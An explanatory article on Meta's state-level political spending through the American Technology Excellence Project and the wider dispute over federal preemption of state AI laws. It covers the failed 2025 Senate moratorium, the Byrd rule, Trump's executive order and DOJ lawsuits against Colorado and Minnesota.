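# The American Technology Excellence Project and the fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

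## What is the American Technology Excellence Project, and what would federal preemption change?

The American Technology Excellence Project is a political group that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, created in September 2025 to help elect state politicians who favour AI development. It is part of a wider dispute over who should regulate AI in the United States. Congress has passed no general AI law, but state legislatures have passed several, and AI companies object to following what they call a "patchwork" of rules that differ from state to state.

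A company with that objection can help elect state legislators who will vote such bills down, which is the purpose of Meta's group. It can also ask Congress to override state laws, which is called federal preemption and rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution. One attempt, a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, failed in July 2025 when the Senate voted 99–1 to strike it from a budget bill. Meta launched its group after that vote and before President Trump renewed the push for preemption with an executive order in December 2025.

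### Managers, aims and a complaint about 1,100 bills

Meta announced the group on 23 September 2025. Its spokesperson Rachel Holland put the investment in the "tens of millions" of dollars, according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation*, and would not yet say which states would come first. Meta chose Brian Baker, a longtime Republican operative, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm, to run the group. A company that wants votes in both Texas, where Republicans control the legislature, and Illinois, where Democrats do, needs allies in both parties.

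Holland listed three aims: defending American technology companies and American leadership in technology, advocating for AI progress, and putting parents in charge of how their children use apps and AI. The third aim fits what Meta wants from legislators on child safety. On its page about political engagement, Meta complains that lawmakers around the world are passing a "patchwork" of laws on teenagers' use of the internet, and calls for legislation that would make app stores verify ages and get a parent's approval before a child downloads anything. Such a law would make Apple and Google, which run the main app stores, responsible for the checks and take some of the pressure off Instagram. Meta's interest in state legislatures therefore extends beyond AI, and a candidate could earn its support on either subject.

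Meta's stated complaint was the number of state bills. Its launch statement, sent to CIO Dive, cited more than 1,100 AI-related bills that states had introduced in 2025. Axios described the same 1,100 as "tech policy proposals", a broader category that could include privacy and social media. Either way, the figure counts bills introduced, and most bills never pass. The National Conference of State Legislatures found that 38 states had adopted or enacted about 100 AI measures by the middle of 2025. If both counts cover the same kinds of measures, about one in eleven passed. Some of those only set up study groups or govern how state agencies use AI, and impose no requirements on a company like Meta.

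So the 1,100 figure is a poor measure of the burden on AI companies. Lucas Hansen, founder of the nonprofit CivAI, told CIO Dive that he found the industry's strong resistance "a bit surprising" because the proposed requirements were not stringent. Meta's worry still has some basis. As Axios pointed out, bills pass far more easily in statehouses than in a gridlocked Congress, and a single strict law in a large state can change how a company operates everywhere. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that Meta lists among the outside groups it works with, took the launch as a sign that state laws had become a real threat to the industry.

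### A super PAC outside the federal system

News reports call the group a super PAC, though Axios's term, "nonfederal PAC", is more exact. Strictly speaking, a super PAC registers with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). It may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Meta's group is a 527 organisation, named after the section of the tax code that exempts political groups from tax. According to ProPublica's *527 Explorer*, a database of these groups' filings, the FEC does not regulate them, and no FEC-style limits apply to who may give to them or how much.

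People still use the looser label because the group raises and spends money in much the same way. A corporation can give unlimited amounts, and the group buys advertisements, mail and phone calls for a candidate without consulting the campaign. Under campaign law, this spending is an independent expenditure.

Meta's group was created to support candidates for state office from either party. Federal law forbids corporations from giving to candidates for Congress or the presidency, and for those races Meta has a separate committee, Meta PAC, which the FEC regulates. Meta can also give directly to state candidates where state law permits, but many states cap those donations. Its 527 groups let it spend more than the caps allow.

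A 527 organisation files Form 8872 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) either monthly or quarterly in an election year, itemising donors who give $200 or more in a year and expenses of $500 or more. A group that works only on state and local races and already files public reports with a state can be exempt. The states where a 527 spends also have their own registers, so anyone tracing the money has to combine IRS filings with records from Texas, Illinois and California, which few people do. Experts told ProPublica that 527s receive little scrutiny and that audits are rare. Lloyd Mayer, a law professor at Notre Dame, said this is because FEC filings are much easier to search, so reporters and opponents find more in them.

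### Following the $65 million

Meta says that it supports state candidates through four 527 organisations. The usually quoted total of $65 million covers only two of them: the American Technology Excellence Project, with $45 million, and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, with $20 million. The two smaller organisations are Forge the Future Project, which supports Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow, which supports Democrats.

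| Group | Role | Money in | Money out |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Technology Excellence Project | Parent group, both parties | $45m from Meta | Refunds to Meta of $22m, July and August 2026 |
| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | California races | $20m from Meta, 2025 | Refund to Meta of $3m, August 2026 |
| Forge the Future Project | Republicans | $2.75m, January to March 2026 | Spending of $1.36m, January to March 2026 |
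| Making Our Tomorrow | Democrats | $2.75m, January to March 2026 | Spending of $694,332, January to March 2026 |

$45 million is a large sum for state politics. The American Technology Excellence Project ranks tenth in contributions among all 527 organisations in ProPublica's database over the latest two years of data. Its rounded total equals that of the Democratic Legislative Campaign Committee, the national party's arm for state legislative races. One company gave its own group about as much as all Democratic donors together gave that committee.

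The Republican and Democratic arms had taken in $5.5 million by the end of March 2026, equal to 12% of the parent group's $45 million. When Meta's plans became public, the parent was expected to pass that $45 million down to them. Both arms were formed in November 2025 and reported no money that year. Each took in $2.75 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* and *Making Our Tomorrow* pages. Together they spent about $2.05 million, under 5% of the parent's money, and ended March with about $3.4 million.

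It is also not clear that this money came from the parent group. In Illinois, Follow the Money IL's *Making Our Tomorrow* page, which displays state filings, lists only one donor, Meta Platforms, Inc., which gave $750,000 on 12 February 2026. In Texas, the Republican arm registered as "Forge the Future Project with Meta" and reported $1.365 million from the company in February alone, according to Waltens, an editor at the conservative news site Texas Scorecard. Neither account lists the American Technology Excellence Project as a donor.

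Meta may have paid the arms directly, on top of the $65 million, in which case the usual total is too low. Or the money may have passed through the parent, with the arms naming Meta in state reports as its true source. The state filings identify a donor for only about $2.1 million of the $5.5 million, so they aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The difference hardly matters to voters, because Meta is the source either way, but anyone adding up the totals could count the same money twice or miss it.

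The two states also account for most of what the arms spent that quarter. The Texas Tribune (2026) put the Texas spending at more than $1.2 million, nearly all the Republican arm had spent by the end of March. IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard* puts the Democratic arm's spending on Illinois primaries at about $750,000, slightly more than the IRS figure for the whole quarter. Neither arm is very independent of the company. The Illinois register lists the chair of Making Our Tomorrow as Brian Rice, which is also the name of the Meta vice-president for public policy whose statement launched the parent group.

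The American Technology Excellence Project returned $22 million to Meta in July and August 2026, and the California group returned $3 million in August, according to a *New York Times* report cited in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). A Meta spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and declined to explain them. They reduced Meta's contributions from $65 million to $40 million before the autumn campaign began, leaving $23 million with the parent group and $17 million with the California group. Accounts of Meta's spending that still use the $65 million figure include the refunded money, which was more than a third of the total.

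### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". A valid federal law therefore overrides a state law that conflicts with it, but deciding when the two conflict is hard.

Sometimes Congress writes into a law that it overrides state law, which lawyers call express preemption. For example, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 forbids states to enforce laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. Judges may still disagree about which state laws "related to" covers, but Congress clearly meant to stop states from regulating in this area.

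When a statute has no such clause, a court may still infer that it displaces state law, which is called implied preemption. The court may conclude that federal rules occupy an entire field, as the Supreme Court did with the registration of foreign nationals in *Arizona v. United States* (2012). It may also find that nobody could obey both laws at once, or that the state law obstructs a federal purpose. The Supreme Court found such an obstruction in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), where an injured driver sued because her car had no airbag. The Court rejected her claim because the federal rule had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and a state duty to fit airbags would have taken that choice away.

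Implied preemption requires a federal law that the state law conflicts with, and there is very little federal law on AI. Opponents of state AI laws therefore need Congress to preempt those laws expressly. An executive order is a weak substitute because a president cannot displace state law without authority from Congress or the Constitution. A federal agency can displace state law by regulation, but only within the powers Congress has given it.

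The effect of federal preemption would depend largely on what Congress put in place of state AI laws. Congress could set a national standard and forbid states to add to it, making the federal rule a ceiling. It could instead set a floor that states may exceed, as federal rules on the privacy of medical records do. Or it could impose a moratorium, which would stop states from making or enforcing their laws for a number of years without setting a federal rule in the meantime.

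The moratorium has a precedent. In 1998 Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, with no federal tax to replace them. It renewed the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. A fixed term is therefore weak evidence that the states will get their power back.

A moratorium also carries a legal risk that a national standard largely avoids. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorising sports betting, holding that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. A law that simply forbids states to pass AI laws looks much like the one the Court struck down. Defenders of a moratorium have a decent reply, though. In the same opinion, the Court approved of the airline deregulation statute, which is also worded as a command to states, reading it as giving airlines a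 federal right to operate free of certain state rules. Defenders of a carefully drafted AI moratorium might argue for the same reading.

### The state laws at stake

California's Senate Bill 53 is the law most closely connected to the dispute over Meta's group. Bowden (2025), in *Meta Launches Super PAC to Influence AI Regulation*, linked the group's launch to bills like SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed six days after Meta's announcement. The law requires the largest developers of frontier models, the models that require the most computation, to publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

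New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires much the same of the same companies but allows 72 hours for an incident report. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The two laws are a fair test of the complaint that state AI rules form a patchwork. Companies must track two different reporting deadlines, but a developer that writes one serious safety protocol has done most of the work needed to comply in both states.

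Colorado is a better example for the complaint, because its law has kept changing. The AI Act of 2024 required developers and users of "high-risk" systems, which help decide matters such as jobs, loans and housing, to take reasonable care against discrimination. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before it took effect, they replaced it with a narrower law that focuses on telling people when automated tools help make such decisions about them. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

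Texas took another approach with its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026. The act forbids anyone to build or deploy an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. A Republican legislature passed it, so Democratic states are not the only ones regulating AI.

The effect on the California law would depend on the type of preemption. Under a moratorium, a developer could stop publishing its safety protocols the next day, and no government could require it to resume. Under a federal ceiling, the developer would follow whatever rule Congress had written, which might be stricter than California's or require almost nothing. A federal floor would leave the California law in force wherever it is stricter. Much would also depend on how the preemption clause defined an AI law. The Texas ban on intentional discrimination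 is plainly one, but a broadly worded clause could also block a negligence suit against a chatbot's maker, even though negligence law is far older than computers.

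## Why did the Senate strike the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws?

The moratorium that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 defined AI laws very broadly and would have stopped states from enforcing most of them until 2035. It failed in the Senate for two main reasons. Several Republican senators wanted to keep their own states' AI laws. Supporters had also put the moratorium in a budget bill, so they tied it to broadband grants to satisfy the Senate's rules, which gave even sympathetic senators a reason to object.

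### The House text

The House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote the moratorium into President Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, and took it up on 13 May, according to Tech Policy Press (2025). Section 43201 of the House-passed text (U.S. Congress) would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing, though not from passing, laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems".

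"Automated decision systems" was the broadest of those terms. It covered any process based on machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics that produced a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace" a human decision. Banks and insurers used such systems long before chatbots. A state rule on how insurers score drivers might therefore have counted as an AI law.

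The House exempted any provision that carries a criminal penalty, as well as laws that help companies deploy AI, for instance by speeding up permits. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* describes generally applicable laws, which treat AI like any other technology, as exempt too. The House wording is less clear because it joins several conditions with "and". On a literal reading, a law had to both promote AI and treat it like comparable technology, and few consumer protection laws would meet both requirements.

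MultiState expected the moratorium to block Colorado's AI Act. The moratorium would also have covered the Texas act and the later California and New York laws on frontier models, since all three rely on civil penalties.

Supporters put the moratorium in a budget bill because they lacked the votes to pass it in an ordinary one. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, seven short of the 60 needed to end debate, but budget reconciliation requires only a simple majority. Section 43201 paired the moratorium with $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernise its computer systems with commercial AI, though the department could have bought the same software regardless of state AI laws.

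### The Byrd rule and the broadband money

The Senate's Byrd rule is meant to keep general legislation out of budget bills. It bars provisions that do not affect the budget or whose budget effect is incidental to their policy purpose, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser, judges whether a provision complies. The House moratorium would probably have failed this test, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025).

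Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to BEAD, the $42.45 billion federal broadband fund, so that he could present the moratorium as a condition on federal spending. The bill would add $500 million to the fund, and a state would have to stop enforcing its AI laws to receive money.

The parliamentarian cleared this approach on the weekend of 21 June, then reopened her review to reconsider how much money the condition covered. On 25 June, Cruz's committee published a new text that called the moratorium a "temporary pause". Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported that the parliamentarian accepted the new text on the understanding that the condition applied only to the new $500 million.

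Cruz and the Democrats disagreed about what a state would lose by keeping its AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*, Cruz's committee said that only states choosing to take some of the new $500 million would have to comply with the moratorium. On that account, a state could keep its laws by giving up only the new money.

One clause let the Commerce Department withdraw grants from any state "not in compliance" with the moratorium, and it did not limit this power to the new money. Bullock and Arnold (2025) concluded in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, that a state could take a small share of the $500 million, enforce an AI law by mistake and lose its entire BEAD grant. Even a state that refused the new money faced some risk. If the department withdrew the state's old grant for another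 reason, such as poor performance, the state could get the money back only by accepting the moratorium.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, went further in a fact sheet, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. She argued that the whole programme could freeze, because states had not yet passed their grants on to the companies that would build the networks. Her example was Utah, a Republican state that requires businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI. Utah had been allotted $317 million. It would have put that sum at risk for a share of the new $500 million worth about $3.7 million, if the department had divided the money in the same proportions.

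Cantwell's reading depends on when money counts as "obligated", which a court might have decided either way. Bullock and Arnold's narrower reading is harder to rebut, because the withdrawal clause doesn't specify any particular funds. Both Democrats and The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, raised the problem. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025), Arnold and Bullock acknowledged that a court might disagree with them, but found that the clause still hadn't been fixed on the afternoon of 30 June, hours before the vote.

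They also pointed out that AI companies could probably sue to stop a state from enforcing its laws. The Byrd rule required the moratorium to be a necessary condition of the grant, and it is hard to describe a right for outsiders to sue as one. Cruz could have fixed both problems by making loss of the new money the only penalty. But a state could then have kept its AI laws at very little cost, which would have made the moratorium much weaker.

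The International Center for Law & Economics favoured a moratorium, but its innovation director, Kristian Stout, warned in *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium* (9 June 2025) that combining AI policy with broadband could harm both.

### A deal that lasted a day

By late June, the moratorium's opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. Labour unions, faith groups and conservative commentators also opposed it. *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban*, an Associated Press story reprinted by MarketBeat, describes a split between Republicans who distrusted large technology companies and those who wanted to free them from regulation. Senate Republicans objected that their states already had valuable AI laws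 and that the moratorium endangered popular broadband grants, Axios reported in *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most vocal of them. Her state's ELVIS Act protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she did not want to lose it. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years. It listed kinds of state law that could survive, including those on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's name, image or voice.

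The exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *The AI Moratorium* that this condition would probably remove the protection Blackburn wanted. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so AI companies bear nearly all of its burden. A law against AI-generated abuse images could fail the test for the same reason. A coalition of more than 130 groups made a similar objection, which Cantwell's office circulated in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

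Supporters thought the danger was exaggerated. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* predicted the opposite problem, that states would disguise AI rules as generally applicable laws. That could well have happened, but it doesn't answer the point about the ELVIS Act, which openly concerns AI. If companies could sue, as Bullock and Arnold expected, Tennessee would have had to defend the act in court before anyone knew what "disproportionate" meant.

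Blackburn withdrew late on Monday 30 June. She said the provision could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", in a statement printed in Tech Policy Press' *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*. She wanted Congress to pass federal laws on children's safety and online privacy before blocking state ones. She then returned to her earlier plan to remove the moratorium altogether, with Cantwell as a co-sponsor.

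During an all-night session on amendments, the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium. The Senate Press Gallery (2025) log records Cruz speaking about AI at 4:04 a.m. on 1 July, voting under way by 4:09 and the result at 4:24. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. The Senate passed the rest of the bill around noon, 51–50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie.

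### How much opposition was there?

The 99 senators who voted to strike the moratorium included Cruz. After the deal collapsed, he blamed "outside interests" and urged the Senate to remove the provision. He acknowledged that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter", a remark that The Hill reported and *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* repeated. His supporters had little reason to go on record defending a provision that was going to fail, especially when the whole bill had no votes to spare. Tillis's vote to keep the moratorium is hard to read as enthusiasm for it, since he also voted against the bill.

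A contested vote might have been close. An amendment to strike the moratorium needed 51 votes if every senator took part, so if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus backed it, four Republicans would have been enough. Blackburn was one, and News From The States' *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill's vote-a-rama* named Josh Hawley, Jerry Moran and Ron Johnson as likely opponents of the moratorium. Other Republicans may have had private doubts, so the true number of opponents could have been higher than 51, but nothing suggests it was near 99.

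In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, written for the Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) came to a similar conclusion, although she opposed the moratorium. She attributed the defeat to poor drafting and the reconciliation rules, and warned that most senators had not rejected the idea itself. Her explanation is persuasive about the size of the vote but gives too little weight to Blackburn, who objected that the moratorium would block laws she valued. Even with better drafting, the bill's sponsors would still have had to decide which of those laws survived.

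### Costs, China and a national market

Supporters argued that following different rules in each state is expensive, particularly for small companies. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) makes the usual argument that large firms may be able to absorb the costs but new ones cannot. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cited a projection that Colorado's AI Act would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less in output by 2030. The Chamber then extended the Colorado results to the whole country, but they are a weak basis for a national estimate because other states declined to copy the act and Colorado replaced it before it took effect.

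Alvarez accepts that small firms may have a real complaint but argues that large companies would gain at least as much from a moratorium. She adds that the industry has often opposed federal privacy bills that would have set a single national rule.

The argument about China builds on the one about costs. After the vote, Doug Kelly of the Meta-backed American Edge Project told Axios that China would benefit from America's "patchwork of red tape" (*How advocates killed the AI moratorium*, 2025). This assumes that state laws slow American developers enough to matter, and supporters of the moratorium offered little evidence of this. A federal standard would also deal with the patchwork, and Cantwell said after the vote that she wanted a national framework that would strengthen American leadership while protecting consumers.

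A better argument is that AI models are sold nationally, so one large state can set the rule for everyone. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) agreed that this is a good case for federal rules on developing models. They thought it was much weaker for uses such as mortgage decisions, where states have long made the rules.

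They also found that the feared conflict between state laws had not occurred by September 2025. Most of the 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024 were narrow. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated child abuse material or other sexual images made without consent, and 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Sixteen states set up bodies to study AI.

Congress can also act quickly if one state goes too far. When Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, Congress overrode the law less than a month after it took effect, replacing it with a weaker federal rule. An AI company would already have spent money preparing to comply by then, but that cost is much smaller than the one supporters of the moratorium described.

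### The $600 billion estimate

In November 2025, after the Senate vote, Congress was considering another attempt at preemption. That month the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, the largest figure in the debate. CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive noted, so its members would benefit from the policy.

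CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) attributes the smaller part of the dividend, $39 billion, to cheaper federal contracts. CCIA assumed that AI makes workers 15% more productive and that uniform rules would raise contractors' use of AI by 20%. Together, these assumptions give a 3% saving on $1.3 trillion of professional services over ten years.

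The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA started from a Penn Wharton projection that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035, worked out the extra output for each year and assumed that the government would collect 17.3% of it in tax.

Penn Wharton projected the effect of AI, but CCIA attributes all of that effect to preemption. Its calculation therefore compares a country with preemption to one in which AI adds nothing to output for ten years. CCIA gives no evidence for its claim that conflicting state laws would delay most of the gains beyond 2035. If preemption were responsible for a tenth of the gain, the extra revenue would be about $56 billion.

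The estimate also depends heavily on its assumptions. In May 2025, the same economist, Trevor Wagener, had put the benefit at up to $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). That version counted $120 billion of extra output every year. In the November version, the extra output grew annually, reaching $659 billion in 2035, and the total benefit more than doubled. Neither figure reliably measures what preemption would save.

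### The case for state laws

Opponents of the moratorium mainly objected that it set no federal rules to replace the state ones. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress rarely preempts state law without a federal replacement. The Consumer Technology Association and other supporters said a pause would give Congress time to write one.

The moratorium might also have removed the pressure for federal rules. In the cases Fu and Phillips-Robins studied, federal rules were most likely when companies feared a growing number of state requirements more than a single national one. A ten-year moratorium would have removed that fear, and companies content with no rules could have waited.

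Child safety divided Republicans more than any other objection. Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee replied in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* that "tech-neutral" laws on child abuse material would survive. But many of the newer laws specifically address AI. Alvarez cites a Utah law that extends the definition of child abuse material to AI-generated images. The House version's exception for criminal laws would have protected the Utah law, but Cruz had dropped that exception from the Senate version.

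Opponents also wanted states to keep testing different approaches, since nobody yet knows which rules work. Alvarez pointed out that large language models did not exist ten years before the moratorium, so a rule fixed for the next ten could become outdated. The National Retail Federation supported the moratorium but conceded that there was "much to learn from the states already regulating AI". Yet it wanted to suspend existing laws as well as new ones, which would have ended most of those states' experiments.

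The federalism objection was partly about states' control over their own institutions. A Texas district court, for example, requires lawyers to certify that they have not used AI to invent evidence or citations, and Alvarez argued that the moratorium could have blocked such rules. Hung (2026) examines the moratorium under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government, and under the doctrine behind *Murphy v. NCAA*, the sports betting case.

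Making the moratorium a condition of a grant partly answered the objection that it was imposed on states, because states may refuse a grant. That answer was weaker if refusal could still put older funding at risk. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not threaten states' existing Medicaid funding to make them expand the programme. States might have challenged the BEAD condition on the same ground, but the Court might not have found the threat coercive, because broadband grants are a far smaller part of state budgets than Medicaid.

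## What have the White House and Congress tried since that vote?

No federal statute has overridden a state AI law since the Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025. Republican leaders tried and failed to put preemption in the annual defence bill that autumn. President Trump then signed an executive order to fight state laws through lawsuits, grant conditions and agency statements, but a year later most of that work was late or unfinished. The bills Congress considered in 2026 were narrower than the moratorium, and one sponsor of the leading bill now wants states to keep their stricter laws.

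### The defence bill and a leaked order

By 19 November 2025, Republicans were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). On 18 November, Trump had called for one federal standard instead of 50 state ones and told Congress to put it in the NDAA or pass it separately.

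The Byrd rule does not apply to the NDAA, so supporters did not have to present preemption as a condition on broadband grants, as they had in the budget bill. Congress also passes a defence bill every year, and few members like to vote against one. But ending debate on it in the Senate takes 60 votes, so Republicans needed at least seven Democrats, and more if senators like Blackburn held out.

They did not find them, and left preemption out of the final bill in December. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. He suggested that a compromise under discussion at the White House might let states keep some power over AI.

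The White House was also preparing to act without Congress. A draft executive order leaked on 19 November, and the AI news site Transformer published it first. Broadband Breakfast (2025) reported that the draft would deny some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Trump signed the order on 11 December, with that clause almost unchanged.

### Suing the states

An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), more or less acknowledges this by calling for a national standard made with Congress. It presents the agencies' work as a check on the most "onerous and excessive" state laws until that standard exists.

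Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The attorney general did so on 9 January 2026 in the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) memo. The federal government needed no new power for this, since it can already sue a state over a law it thinks is unconstitutional or preempted.

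Winning in court is harder. The order suggests arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, or that existing federal regulations preempt them. The Supreme Court weakened the commerce argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's rules on pork sales even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The preemption argument is hard to make because there are few federal rules on AI.

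The government can reply that one large state's rule binds developers everywhere. That argument is fair for laws that change how a model behaves, but much weaker for disclosure laws like California's.

The order also lets the department use any other legal theory, according to an analysis by LawAI, the Institute for Law and AI. The department used one in its first big case. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado in April 2026 over the state's 2024 AI Act, and on 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the suit. It argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent even unintentional disparities between groups defined by traits such as race and sex, but exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

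The department's complaint did not mention effects on other states, and its press statement did not mention the task force, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The firm thought the intervention could still have resulted from Trump's order.

Colorado offered little resistance. Its attorney general joined xAI and the department in asking the court to suspend the deadlines in the case. On 27 April a magistrate judge protected companies from penalties until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported. Governor Jared Polis signed the narrower replacement on 14 May, before any court had ruled. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended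 in October and the case continued.

The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado without winning in court. It is less clear how much the lawsuit contributed, because legislators had already postponed the act in 2025, before the executive order. The lawsuit probably sped up a rewrite that would have happened anyway.

Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, which alters a picture of someone to show realistic intimate parts that were not in the original. The law set penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment by restricting speech. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026).

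The court refused a temporary restraining order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, attributes the second refusal mainly to xAI's waiting about three months after the law passed to sue. The judge also found no irreparable harm, and found that the public interest and the balance of harms favoured the state "steeply". The judge did not discuss whether xAI's First Amendment argument was likely to succeed, so the ruling gives little indication of whether such bans are constitutional. xAI appealed the same day.

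### The list and the broadband money

Much of the rest of the order depends on a list of "onerous" state laws that the Commerce Department was supposed to publish by 11 March 2026. The order does not define "onerous", but it requires the list to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.

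The department's authority here is its general power to study and advise on communications policy, so listing a law would not invalidate it. Critics can fairly object that officials would be labelling laws unconstitutional before any judge had considered them. Under the order, the list would determine who gets money, although the department could answer that it is only an opinion.

The department missed the deadline and had published nothing by 24 April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), published on 29 November, reviews the year's federal efforts and does not mention a list. One difficulty may be political, since an honest list might have to include laws from Texas or Utah, and a list of only Democratic states would look partisan in court.

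Trump's order put far more money at stake than the Senate's moratorium, in which Cruz had offered states a share of $500 million in new BEAD funds. The order covers the roughly $21 billion left in the BEAD broadband programme after states had chosen which networks to fund. States hoped to spend this "non-deployment" money on other things, but the order makes any state with a listed law ineligible for it "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

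That last phrase matters because Congress sets the conditions on federal grants and never attached one about AI to BEAD. The Senate had just voted to remove a proposed one. In the administration's favour, the broadband statute gives the Commerce Department some discretion over how states use leftover money. Courts also expect a grant condition to relate to the purpose of the grant, and Trump's order addresses this by requiring the department to explain how fragmented AI rules threaten broadband projects. That would be difficult to explain, because rules like Colorado's on hiring software have very little to do with laying cable.

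The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, postponed its guidance five days before the March deadline. Its head, Arielle Roth, said the agency needed more time to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). On 3 September, NTIA said some of the $21 billion would go to homes and businesses that last year's bidding had missed. A day later, it said more guidance on non-deployment funds would not come right away, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026).

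The lobbying firm Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* found it unclear how the department would enforce the AI condition. The condition cannot apply to any state until the department publishes a list.

In another clause, which goes beyond broadband, Trump directed every agency to consider whether its discretionary grants could depend on a state having no conflicting AI law. A state that already had one could instead sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money. This is close to the bargain that the Senate rejected, but it applies to grants across the whole government. It faces the same objection, that Congress must authorise the condition.

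### The FCC and the FTC

Trump also wanted two regulators to override state laws directly. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state rules. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the obvious targets.

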